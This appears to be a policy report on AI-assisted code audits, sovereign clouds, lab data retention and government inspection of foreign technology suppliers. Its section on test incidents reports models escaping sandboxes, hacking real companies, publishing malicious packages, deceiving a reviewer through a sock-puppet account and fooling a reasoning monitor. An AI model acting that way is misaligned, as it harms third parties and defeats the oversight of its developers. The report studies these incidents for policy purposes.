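The Korean evidence supports him only in part. Between 30 September and 3 November, 37 Korean financial companies reported 40 incidents, which exposed more than 473,000 records. Network separation was still the general rule, so it did not keep the industry safe. But the totals combine banks, insurers and cryptocurrency firms, and they don't distinguish break-ins to separated systems from attacks on public websites, which the rule never protected. The first-round tests showed that the models were fast, but speed makes a bank safer only if the models find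 real flaws and the bank fixes them. The regulator making the case for speed also wants to relax the rule.

A rule that only fixes where a company stores its data seems to offer the worst trade-off. It can keep an operator from using a hosted product, yet an American company's server in Mumbai or Frankfurt usually remains within reach of a US court order. Hwang's proposal to vary the level of separation with the importance of the system looks better than either a blanket ban or full repeal. A bank could let a US model read the code of its mobile app, much of which customers already have on their phones, but keep it away from the system that settles payments between banks.

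Reporting rules also have benefits. A government that learns of a flaw early can warn other users of the same product, and a vendor with a deadline can't leave a serious flaw unreported for years. But the rules create a central government store of unpatched flaws, much like the internal Microsoft database that hackers broke into in 2013.

AI audits make it riskier to report flaws to governments early, because the audits find flaws much faster than people repair them. If all the serious flaws from Project Glasswing's first month had been in products under the Chinese rule, the ministry would have held descriptions of nearly all of them before a fix existed. Under the European rule, governments would have heard only about the ones that attackers were already using. The European rule gives governments less early warning, but it is safer when audits find so many flaws.

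All four legal systems leave operators largely free to run a downloaded open-weight model inside their own networks. The European Commission's action plan encourages operators of critical infrastructure to start looking for flaws with AI they can already get, including open-source models. Operators with the most sensitive code will feel the most pressure to run open-weight models this way, and those that do will search for flaws with weaker models than Anthropic's or OpenAI's best.

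## Sovereign clouds run with US technology

An operator that wants neither to send its code to an American lab nor to search it with a weaker model at home can look for a sovereign cloud. In Europe, many of these clouds run American software because European buyers depend heavily on it. Cigref, an association of large French companies' IT directors, estimated in April 2025 that 83% of Europe's spending on business software and cloud services goes to US firms (Journal du Net, *Comparatif : que valent les clouds dits souverains des hyperscalers ?*, 2026). European providers' share of their home cloud market fell from about 29% in 2017 to about 15% in 2022, according to Commission figures (Inside Global Tech, *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth*, 2026).

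Europeans have tried to build clouds without American technology. In 2012 the French state invested in two domestic clouds, Cloudwatt and Numergy, and both failed. IDM's *Why sovereign cloud is harder than it sounds* reports a talk on almost two decades of such attempts, most of them now defunct or nearly so. Cloudwatt's industrial backers, the telecoms company Orange and the defence and electronics group Thales, now both run sovereign clouds on American software.

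### What a sovereign cloud changes

*What cloud sovereignty really means* (Uptime Institute, 2026) points out that sellers use the label "sovereign cloud" loosely and that the features behind it differ greatly between providers. Storage location is the easiest feature to change, but changing it does little by itself to reduce exposure risk, because a US order applies to any data a company controls, wherever it is stored.

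Staff matter more. Amit Eyal Govrin, an analyst at theCUBE Research, gave the example of a German customer using Amazon's ordinary Frankfurt data centres. If those data centres fail, the alert may go to an engineer in Seattle or Hyderabad, and an engineer who can repair a system can often read the data on it. Sovereign clouds therefore usually restrict operating work to people living in the EU, and sometimes to EU citizens.

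The client can also hold the encryption keys. This protects stored files, but it doesn't protect code while a model is reading it unless the hardware shields the running program.

Updates are the hardest part of a sovereign cloud to remove from US control. The maker of a cloud platform constantly changes its enormous codebase, often to close security holes. It could hide something in an update or stop sending updates. Without them, the platform would keep working for a while but become steadily easier to break into, probably faster than in the past because attackers can now also use AI to search for flaws.

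Ownership decides which company receives a foreign government's order and whether it can refuse. Here the main designs differ sharply.

### S3NS, Bleu, Delos and Amazon's European cloud

S3NS, a French company controlled by Thales, uses its own staff to run a separate copy of Google's cloud platform in France. It quarantines and tests new software from Google before installing it. Bleu, which is owned by Orange and Capgemini and in which Microsoft holds no shares, offers Microsoft's Azure cloud and 365 office software under a similar arrangement. Delos, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, does the same for Germany's public administration.

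In all three, a European company runs software written by an American company. Google and Microsoft normally cannot open the files, which reduces the risk that a US warrant served on either would expose them. The European owners are still not beyond the reach of US courts. Thales, Capgemini and SAP all have large American businesses, and a US court could try to use that to reach data held by their European subsidiaries.

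In 2024 Canada's federal police ordered the French provider OVHcloud to produce customer data stored in Europe and Australia, citing the company's Canadian subsidiary, and in September 2025 an Ontario court upheld the order. A European owner with no business abroad would be safer from foreign orders, but few such companies are big enough to run a large cloud.

Amazon kept ownership of its AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in Brandenburg on 15 January 2026. It promised to keep the cloud physically and logically separate from its other data centres, according to S&P Global. EU Alternative's *Choosing an EU Cloud Provider in 2026* (2026) reports that German subsidiaries operate it with EU-resident staff and an independent advisory board. Amazon says that the cloud could keep running if it lost its connection to the rest of the world, and that staff in Europe would have a copy of the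 source code they need to maintain it.

This arrangement protects well against a severed cable and decently against a short political quarrel. It is weaker against a disclosure order, because Amazon in Seattle still owns the subsidiaries. EU Alternative notes that lawyers dispute how far the CLOUD Act reaches into foreign subsidiaries. A judge would probably ask whether the parent can in practice get the files, and Amazon's separation of staff and systems would help it argue that it can't.

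Yew, Creasey and Venkatasubramanian criticised such products in *'Sovereignty' Myth-Making in the AI Race* (2025) as "sovereignty as a service", in which a company that can update software remotely can also switch it off. This criticism applies more to a cloud that the American supplier runs itself than to S3NS, which Google cannot switch off but could stop sending updates to.

The European Commission has accepted the S3NS model for some of its own work. In April 2026 it awarded a €180 million contract for sovereign cloud services to four groups of providers. One group, led by the Belgian telecoms company Proximus, uses services from S3NS, Clarence and the AI company Mistral, according to the European Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026). Clarence, in Luxembourg, runs a version of Google's cloud that is disconnected from Google.

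The European Commission scored bidders partly on their exposure to foreign laws such as the CLOUD Act and on whether they could keep operating securely if a vendor withdrew support. The Next Web interpreted the result as a sign that non-European technology can count as sovereign if the governance around it is strict enough.

### SecNumCloud and its ownership limits

France's test for such clouds is SecNumCloud, a certification from ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency. It began as a security standard, and the 2022 version, 3.2, added protection against foreign law. The provider must have its head office in the EU and must store and process clients' data there. A single non-EU shareholder may hold at most 24% of its capital or voting rights, and all non-EU shareholders together may hold at most 39%. Outside suppliers must not be able to access the data.

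Amazon's European cloud cannot get certification from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, because Amazon owns all of it. ANSSI certified S3NS's main service in December 2025, when Bleu was still working towards certification. Since 2024, French law has required state bodies to protect their most sensitive cloud data from access by non-EU governments, which in practice pushes them towards certified providers.

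The limits on shares are precise, but those on software are much less so. Google's engineers still write nearly all the software S3NS runs. Vincent Strubel, the head of ANSSI, has defended the label by arguing that no cloud provider, European or otherwise, controls every component it depends on. That is true, but some dependencies are easier to replace than others, and a whole cloud platform is among the hardest.

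The law firm CMS makes the opposite complaint in *Balancing sovereignty and innovation*, calling tests based on ownership and jurisdiction blunt and arguably ineffective in such an interconnected industry. Ownership seems sensible to measure for disclosure orders at least, because it strongly affects who has to answer them, but it is of little use for judging cut-off risk.

### Microsoft's testimony and the companies' replies

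The best-known evidence for such limits comes from a French Senate hearing in June 2025, where Microsoft's Anton Carniaux said he could not guarantee that French data would be protected from American orders. Microsoft would resist a badly founded request, he said, but would have to comply with a valid one. A colleague at the same hearing said that, on the technical side, European customers' data had stayed in Europe since January 2025.

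Carniaux's testimony was about data that Microsoft itself holds, so it doesn't apply to every cloud that uses Microsoft software, though people often quote it that way. If Bleu works as designed, Microsoft has no files to hand over, and the question is whether Orange and Capgemini could be made to hand them over.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had given a broader reply a few weeks before the hearing. He promised to fight in court any order to suspend cloud services in Europe, to write that promise into contracts with European governments, and to keep backup copies of Microsoft's code in Switzerland for European partners to use if necessary. These commitments address the risk of a cut-off, and a lawsuit might well succeed eventually. But Anthropic had about 90 minutes to obey the June order, so a promise to sue would not have kept Fable 5 running that evening.

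Amazon replied that the CLOUD Act applies to any provider doing business in the United States, including European ones. This is largely right, so a European owner's American interests deserve a close look. But Amazon is still more exposed to US orders, because a US court has little trouble ordering it to produce its data, while an order for data held by a French subsidiary of Thales would raise harder questions about control.

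In a scorecard published in November 2026, theCUBE Research reached a similar verdict about the industry. It graded seven large cloud providers on 40 offerings in five regions, and none had an answer to the CLOUD Act, as Anthony reported in *Scientific simulation meets AI sovereignty and the CLOUD Act* (2026). TheCUBE Research based its 117 grades on 17 yes-or-no tests and assessed legal exposure separately.

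Govrin, the scorecard's author, also runs Agentcy Labs, which sells to companies worried about dependence on outside suppliers (SiliconANGLE, *Sovereign or not?*, 2026). He therefore gains if buyers distrust the big clouds. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sovereign AI* (2026), the grades also measure what vendors document, supplemented by eleven interviews with technology buyers. The CLOUD Act result is still believable, mostly because it is close to a legal truism that an American company remains under American jurisdiction however it designs its services. The company can only avoid holding anything worth demanding, and the ordinary grades for location and staffing measure that badly.

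### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed writing tests of this kind into EU law. Washington's order to Anthropic nine days later was a stronger argument for the proposal than any in the Commission's own documents. The proposal, COM(2026) 502, would create four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services and require public bodies to buy services that meet at least the first. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) sets out the criteria in an annex.

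Level 1 requires the provider to be established in the EU and to keep equipment and customer data there, unless the public body asks otherwise. Providers assess their own compliance. Under a clause directly relevant to code audits, a provider under foreign control must guarantee that no law or practice in that country requires it to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. China's two-day reporting rule is an obvious target, and a Chinese-owned provider would probably fail.

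American providers would probably pass, since US law has no comparable general duty to report flaws. The clause wouldn't stop an intelligence agency from demanding a findings list under Section 702, because a demand for one client's data is not a standing duty to report. The clause also binds the cloud provider, so it would cover an AI lab only through the lab's relationship with that provider.

Level 2 also requires outside auditors to review the service every year. All staff and equipment involved must be in the EU. A foreign-controlled provider has to show that it has prevented foreign access to customer data and foreign disruption of the service, and that its owner's government can't make it apply sanctions that EU or national law does not recognise. The sanctions requirement follows a 2025 dispute over the International Criminal Court, whose prosecutor reportedly lost access to a Microsoft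 email account after the US sanctioned him. Microsoft denied suspending its services to the court.

The location and staffing of Amazon's European cloud look designed for something like level 2. To reach it, Amazon would have to convince an auditor that it has prevented access the US government can order it to provide, which would be difficult. Whether it succeeds may depend on how strictly auditors read "necessary" measures, and the Commission has kept the power to write detailed rules for those measures.

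Level 2 providers must also arrange source code audits of security-relevant components from foreign software makers, block remote features that could disrupt the service, and plan a migration in case a foreign government restricts the supply. In such audits, Google and Microsoft would show their code to people abroad.

Level 3 excludes foreign-controlled providers unless they come from a country the European Commission has approved. According to the Commission, an approved country must have a relevant EU data protection decision, an open cloud market, and no measures that could force a provider to disrupt its service or that impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology. The June order looks like a clear example of such a measure, so the United States has little chance if the conditions are read literally. Britain, Switzerland and Japan, whose governments the Commission consulted on its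 plans, seem likelier candidates. But approval is a political decision, and American trade negotiators will surely ask for it.

Level 4 has no such exception. The provider must have effective control of all its software, and nobody abroad may control its development. S3NS, Bleu and Delos would presumably fail, because Google and Microsoft control the development of the software these clouds use. The three seem more likely to qualify for level 3. The criteria don't cover hardware, so even a level 4 cloud could run on American chips.

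It is unclear how an American AI model would fit into level 3. If the lab counts as a subcontractor, its foreign ownership would exclude it. The annex defines subcontractors as third parties with a direct contract that contribute to providing the service, which could describe a lab that licenses a model to S3NS. If the model instead counts as a software component that the European provider installs and runs, the provider could use it, subject to the supply-chain checks. The final text's wording on this could decide whether Europe's more sensitive public bodies can have an American model audit their code in a sovereign cloud.

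Member states would have a year after the law takes effect to work out which public activities need level 2, 3 or 4, and a body that had to move would get up to 12 months to do it. A public body may still buy an unrecognised service if no adequate alternative exists, and a cyber agency could plausibly argue that none exists for a Mythos-class model.

Private companies in sectors such as energy can choose whether to assess their own needs, though the Commission could later require them to. A privately owned grid operator could therefore keep using any cloud it liked.

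The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must still agree to the proposal under the ordinary procedure, according to the Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* file. A tracker, BILL (2026), recorded it at first reading in both institutions on 16 June. The law firm Covington, on its blog Inside Global Tech, expects the assurance levels to be one of the main political fights. Even without delays, most rules would apply only a year after publication, too late for an operator choosing a cloud this winter. The Commission assumes a start-up period from 2028 to 2030 in its budget plan.

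States may make cheaper progress by learning more about the clouds they already use. Chung (2026) argues in *Redefining Digital Sovereignty* that sovereignty is better understood as a capacity to inspect and direct technology than as exclusive control, and that governments often can't audit the systems they rely on. On that view, the source code audits in level 2 could matter more than the restrictions on foreign control in level 3.

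### Which of these clouds have the strongest models

A sovereign cloud could pass all of these tests and still be of little use for an audit if its best AI model is mediocre. The cloud copies the supplier's platform, but access to the newest models is a separate commercial decision.

Google has gone furthest in offering its own models. In August 2025 it made Gemini, a frontier model family, available on the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud, which runs on machines with no connection to Google or the internet. A client who could afford the hardware could use Gemini to read code without Google seeing anything. The installed version may lag behind the one Google sells online because the machines can't download updates directly.

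OpenAI and SAP announced in September 2025 that they would bring OpenAI's models to Delos for German public employees, with a launch planned for 2026. They described administrative work such as managing records, which is very different from security testing such as attacking a copy of a substation controller. Amazon included Bedrock, its service for renting AI models, in the plans for its European cloud, but each outside lab decides whether to put its models there. The Proximus group can offer Mistral's models.

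None of this amounts to access to the strongest cyber models. Under its Project Glasswing terms, Anthropic offered Mythos through its own service and the ordinary clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. ENISA has had Mythos 5 since about September, but neither ENISA nor Anthropic has disclosed where the model runs. An operator should assume that Mythos and OpenAI's cyber models are unavailable in sovereign clouds unless the lab confirms otherwise, and should ask which version it would get.

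Technical obstacles are probably not what keeps the labs' models out of sovereign clouds. In 2024 Microsoft put GPT-4 into an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies, and in 2025 Anthropic announced models for American agencies that handle classified material. The labs will install models in closed environments for customers they trust, so far mostly their own government.

One reason for caution is theft, because a stolen copy of a model's weights can't be recalled. Another is monitoring for misuse. Anthropic requires a 30-day record of what users ask its Mythos-class models, and a fully disconnected cloud would have to keep that record itself. That seems solvable, since Amazon and Google already hold the records on their clouds, and Thales or SAP could hold them in Europe with reviewers the lab had approved.

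Export law is the more awkward obstacle. The June order rested on the doubtful theory that using a model over the internet is an export. Sending the weights to a data centre that Thales runs in France would much more clearly be one. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule controlling exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply, but the US government could bring back something similar.

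A sovereign cloud shifts some of the cut-off risk to before delivery. At that stage, the US government has clearer legal power to block the model than it had over Fable 5. After delivery, it would find the model harder to take away, although it could stop new versions. American export rules can also apply to American technology in foreign hands. A company like SAP or Thales, which has a lot of American business to lose, might switch the model off rather than test whether the rules apply.

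This could still be a good arrangement for the grid operator. It needs nine months to fix its forty flaws, and an installed model would remain useful for checking patches throughout, even without updates. The cloud underneath would be the more urgent worry, because it would hold the list of findings while its own security holes went unpatched.

### The intelligence services that changed supplier

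Some European domestic intelligence agencies have chosen to leave an American supplier altogether. France's DGSI announced in June 2026 that it would replace Palantir, the US data-analysis company, with the French firm ChapsVision, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Germany's Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution has also changed vendors. The think tank expects a gradual split in which European systems handle national security data while businesses keep using American ones.

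The French decision came slowly. The DGSI began using Palantir in 2016, after the Paris attacks, and Palantir announced a three-year renewal in December 2025. Six months later the agency had a French product it was willing to rely on. Palantir's software sorts and connects data, which several European firms can also do. An agency would find it much harder to replace Mythos with a European model, so for code audits it still has to choose between an American model on American terms and a weaker one on its own terms.

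## What AI labs keep from client code, and their security record

An operator that uses an American model on American terms also accepts the lab's rules for handling the code it sends. The three big labs make similar promises about training. Anthropic has never trained on business clients' data without explicit permission "and never will", according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. OpenAI has not trained on data sent through its API since March 2023 unless the client opts in. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* rules out training without the client's permission or instruction.

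The labs differ more on storage, and their strongest cyber models have their own rules. The table gives the main terms as of December 2026.

| Lab | Ordinary business models | Restricted cyber models | Lab staff who may read the cyber records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's *Covered Models* | Standard storage; zero data retention for eligible clients | Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2: all prompts and outputs, for at least 30 days | A few approved reviewers, for example after an automated flag |
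| OpenAI | Monitoring logs for up to 30 days; zero data retention for approved clients | GPT-6 Cyber: zero data retention only with separate approval and extra monitoring | Nobody, while that monitoring arrangement applies |
| Google Cloud | Flagged prompts for up to 90 days; none by default for clients with a master agreement | Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive): prompts and responses for up to 30 days, in the client's own cloud environment | Authorised staff, for flagged prompts; nobody by default for clients with a master agreement |

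Anthropic keeps records for longer than 30 days if it is investigating a safety problem or the law requires it. The grid operator's most dangerous records are the most likely to be flagged, so Anthropic would probably keep them longest. Anthropic logs every time a reviewer opens a client's material, and reviewers can't alter the log.

Google's terms are the most favorable for a large client, since a ministry could probably negotiate a master agreement. But Google promises more in its advertising than in its terms. Google Cloud advertises "zero retention of source code data" in CodeMender, its tool for finding and fixing flaws. CodeMender does store snippets of the code and proposed changes while a scan is running, for up to seven days, and clears the code within seconds of the scan ending.

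CodeMender is part of the Fairwind Program, which Google opened on 2 September to governments, infrastructure operators and technology companies. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) reports that the programme had more than 650 partners at its launch. Google checks each applicant's security history, and only a member's own security teams may use the programme's model, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. Google's special storage terms cover only Gemini 4 Argon, not the programme's model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, so members without a master agreement seem to fall under the ordinary 90-day rule.

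A client that uses Google's cloud to keep its code away from Anthropic gets only partial separation. Google keeps the records, but it requires users of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to let it share them with Anthropic for abuse monitoring.

OpenAI lets clients store data in ten regions, including India and South Korea, but it guarantees local processing only in the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. An Indian company could therefore store its data in India and still have its code processed abroad.

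### Watching for misuse without reading the code

A lab that deleted all traffic immediately would miss some attacks. An attacker can send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request until one gets through, and each looks like a minor oddity on its own. According to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*, OpenAI gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access, or what security tools can detect, in another.

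The grid operator's audit would look just like this. Its engineers would ask the model to find weaknesses in switching software, then to write a working attack, then to check whether several small flaws combine into a large one. The AI lab can't easily tell these engineers from saboteurs without knowing who they are and monitoring their activity over days, but their conversations with the model are what the operator most wants to keep private.

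Monitoring can also protect the client. Some of the misuse Anthropic has seen involved stolen business accounts. An intruder with an engineer's password could ask the model for the same forty flaws, and the lab might notice the unusual activity before the operator did.

Anthropic conceded in a risk report that storing data would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", but considered it essential. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI announced in August as a way to serve its most advanced models without keeping clients' data.

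According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), conversations under zero data retention stay on storage the client controls. An automated system reads related conversations together and sends OpenAI only the category and severity of anything suspicious. The client gets the full alert and can show OpenAI the material if it wants to appeal.

Anthropic followed in September with a similar plan, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Clients can keep the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys, and flags go to the client's staff. Anthropic designed the plan with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important. It gives Amazon, Microsoft and Google services as examples of suitable storage, so a European client might move its records from one American company to another. Holding the keys would help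 protect the records, except while the monitoring system is reading the text.

Neither plan removes the conflict. Alerting the client works well against a rogue employee or a stolen password, but poorly if the client itself is using the model to attack someone. This may be why Anthropic has been more generous with Fable, whose filters block much dangerous work, than with Mythos. Until the new system is ready, Anthropic is offering eligible clients zero data retention on the Fable models for internal use. The offer does not mention any Mythos model, and Anthropic can withdraw it.

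OpenAI allows zero data retention on GPT-6 Cyber if the client has Private Safety Processing in place. Approval for Daybreak, the security suite through which OpenAI now gives vetted clients its cyber models, does not include zero retention. OpenAI can also withdraw it from a client, with written notice, to investigate or prevent severe misuse, and its staff may then read whatever its filters flag. A foreign government can therefore use a strong cyber model without routine storage of its data, but it can't get a promise that OpenAI staff will never read that data.

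### The April break-in through a contractor

A handful of people in a private chat group got past Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview the day the company announced the model, Bloomberg reported two weeks later. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The group guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

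The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. It had reportedly not used the model for attacks. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond the contractor's environment, according to The Next Web.

David Lindner, security chief at the software firm Contrast Security, concluded that China must already have broken in as well. He offered no evidence, but his reasoning about the number of people with access is sound. About 40 companies had the model, so thousands of people could probably reach it, and any of them could leak access.

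The group reached the model, but there is no report that it saw any client's code or findings. The break-in is therefore poor evidence about how well Anthropic guards its clients' records. It does show that the lab's security depends on its contractors, and audits can involve contractors too. Outside reviewers checked the severity of Mythos Preview's findings in April, and outside firms confirm the flaws it finds in open-source software. The grid operator should ask whether any such firm would handle its list of forty flaws.

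Anthropic was already tightening its defences. In early April its security team began a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems holding model weights or customer data. This is good for clients, but it implies that too many people and programs had such access until this spring.

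### Models that attacked real companies during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sealed environment through an unknown flaw and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Fortune (2026). On 30 July Anthropic reported that it had searched its own records and found three break-ins by its Claude models. In September it reported a fourth, which had happened in January.

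All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden text. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave it access.

In one exercise, the invented company shared its name with a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company in four runs, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In another exercise, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to gain further access.

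A third model, which Anthropic had not released, scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company before concluding that the target was real and stopping. When Anthropic reran the exercise from various points, the model usually kept attacking, so it may have stopped by chance.

Anthropic at first described these cases as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. It withdrew that judgement after a longer study, in which it found that the models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In reruns with altered evidence, clearer signs that the surroundings were real barely changed what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. The second account is more believable because it went against Anthropic's own interest.

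The tests involved no client code and ran on separate machines without access to customer data. They also used instructions to attack something, which auditors are not normally given. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and calculates that Fable 5's filters would have blocked the three main incidents.

This reassurance doesn't extend to clients with the most critical code. Approved partners get Mythos 5 without those filters, since the filters would also block legitimate security work. Mythos 5, the version ENISA was testing in September, also had the worst record. In a simulated version of the exercise, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.

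Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything in its four cases, but Britain's AI Security Institute found deception in its own tests that July. The institute had switched off the filters and deliberately given the models internet access. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a stranger's open-source project, according to the institute's paper, quoted in Willison (2026). When someone warned that the code was malware, the model denied it and posed as an independent reviewer from a second account to back up the denial. The attempt failed, and the institute knows of no real harm.

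The danger for the grid operator comes during the testing stage of an audit, when the model runs the software and tries to break it. If the test machine has a forgotten connection to the live network, the model may treat a working substation as part of the exercise. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to check before each run that the environment is sealed. It also wants prompts to give explicit instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of describing the set-up, since the description may be wrong, and it wants a live monitor to end any run that goes outside its limits. An operator can take the same precautions when it runs its own tests, but it has to trust the lab to take them when it uses the lab's service.

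Monitoring does not catch everything either. In Anthropic's tests, its new live monitors reliably caught these behaviours. A separate monitor, which reads the model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's statement that everything was simulated.

Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models, Muse Spark, had broken into another company's systems. According to Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, Meta blamed a mistake by Irregular, an outside testing firm. Irregular had also hosted the exercises in Anthropic's cases. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) contrasts these configuration errors with the OpenAI case, in which the model found the way out itself.

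In September, Google confirmed that Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May, again during a test by Irregular. Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that the models took no information. In one case the model guessed passwords, and in the other two it used credentials from a public repository. It stopped each time after working out that the company was real.

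On the evidence so far, Gemini behaved better than Claude, but Google was slower to tell the public. Anthropic published its first three cases within a week of finding them. Google had known about the break-ins since July but confirmed them only after the Wall Street Journal asked, saying they had done no harm and so did not warrant disclosure. An owner of critical code should have a contract that requires the lab to report any unauthorised access, harmful or not, so that the lab does not decide what warrants disclosure.

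Of the organisations that Claude entered, Anthropic had reached two by 30 July, and neither had noticed. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January case, which its first search of 141,006 test runs had missed. A small utility might therefore learn of a similar accident only if the lab looked for it and reported it honestly.

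## Opening up to inspectors: Huawei, Kaspersky, Microsoft and the AI labs

A client that does not want to rely on a lab's own account of its accidents could ask the lab to let outsiders inspect it. Technology companies have tried this before, usually when foreign governments distrusted them. Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, funded a centre in England where security-cleared staff took its products apart. The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky opened about a dozen rooms around the world where officials could read its code, and Microsoft has let governments read the code of Windows since 2003. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began hosting outside researchers in their offices.

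### The Huawei centre in Banbury

Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement with the British government, because its equipment was in Britain's phone and broadband networks. Huawei owned the centre, but the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, decided which products the staff examined and sponsored their security clearances. From 2014 a senior GCHQ official, and from 2016 the head of the NCSC, chaired an oversight board, with a Huawei executive as deputy. Every year the accountants Ernst & Young checked for the board whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering in the centre's work.

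In 2018 the centre's 38 staff evaluated 39 products and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to British network operators, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019*. Many were elementary, such as default passwords and messages from the public that could overflow a program's memory. Some flaws the centre had reported in one version of a product remained in the next. The NCSC saw "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering, but did not believe the Chinese state had caused them. These findings are useful evidence, but reading the code could not have settled whether any flaw was planted, because a deliberate flaw can look just like a careless one.

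The centre also struggled to show that the code it read was the code running in British networks. A compiler turns source code into a binary, the version that runs on the equipment. If the same source and tools always produce an equivalent binary, an inspector can build a copy and compare it with the one in a phone mast. Huawei's way of building software made this nearly impossible, because its build machines still held leftovers from earlier jobs and some of its tools did not produce the same output every time. Huawei supplied four products for the test. The centre had managed a repeatable build of one, and no British operator could install that version because it was incompatible with the rest of their networks. The board concluded that nobody could be confident that the inspected code matched the shipped product.

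Huawei did improve on this point. By the end of 2020 it had supplied eight builds that the centre could link to the source code, and it had fixed every vulnerability the centre reported that year, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*. But the board saw no overall improvement in the quality of the software. The previous annual report had described a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use, according to Converge Digest's summary.

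In January 2020 the British government decided that Huawei could supply a limited part of the country's 5G networks, on condition that the inspections continued. In May the United States extended its export rules to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American technology. On 14 July Britain told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of the year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The official reason was that the American rules would make it harder for the NCSC and the centre to vouch for some products, presumably because Huawei would have to redesign them around unfamiliar chips. Pressure for a ban from Washington and many Conservative members of parliament probably also played a part.

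American sanctions also nearly stopped the inspections. The centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which was on a US list of companies that need a licence to receive American technology. In November 2020 Huawei moved the centre into a new company that was not on the list. The board called this the only way to keep the centre going.

Britain benefited from ten years of inspecting Huawei's equipment, although the inspections did not keep the company in the network. Operators knew which equipment was weak and could plan around it. However, the arrangement depended on Huawei's cooperation, and the company could slow it down without refusing anything. In 2020, six of the nine pieces of hardware that the centre requested arrived after the agreed date, and a contractual dispute limited the NCSC's choice of products to test. The public also could no longer follow the work. The government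 had published no annual report since 2021, according to City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*.

### Kaspersky's code rooms and Swiss servers

An antivirus program can read almost every file on a computer, send suspicious ones to its maker and install updates many times a day. In 2017 American newspapers reported that Russian hackers had used Kaspersky's program to find secret NSA files on a contractor's home computer. Kaspersky replied that its software had uploaded the files automatically because they contained hacking tools, and that its founder had ordered staff to delete them. That September the US government told its civilian agencies to remove Kaspersky's products.

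A month later Kaspersky announced its Global Transparency Initiative. It opened a transparency centre in Zurich in 2018 and others on several continents, where government officials and business customers could read the source code, the updates and the rules for detecting malware. They could also rebuild the product and compare it with the version on sale, the test that Huawei had failed. Kaspersky moved the storage and processing of suspicious files from Russia to Switzerland, starting with those from European customers. It also paid outside auditors to check how it developed and released updates.

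Less than three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, advised users to replace Kaspersky's antivirus software. It argued that a Russian manufacturer could attack its customers willingly or under compulsion, or that someone could misuse its systems for an attack without its knowledge. The BSI did not say that anyone had found a fault in the code. Kaspersky called the warning political and went to court, but lost in Cologne and again on appeal in Münster. The Cologne judges considered it practically impossible to permanently monitor the source code and every update.

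In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned the sale of Kaspersky's antivirus software in the United States, and the company had to stop sending updates to American customers at the end of September. Kaspersky had offered to let an independent party check its updates. Commerce decided that only a ban would be enough, because the Russian government could order the company to hand over customers' data, plant malicious code or withhold updates.

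Commerce had a reasonable case, because a visitor to the Zurich centre inspected one version of a product that changed again the same day. But two of its arguments, that a government could demand customers' data or withhold the product, also apply to an American AI lab. Commerce itself withheld Fable 5 from the world two years later. The risk is smaller with an American company, which has much more freedom than a Russian one to resist its government and can sue it. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and stayed in business. But a European agency could still apply the BSI's reasoning to an American supplier with few changes.

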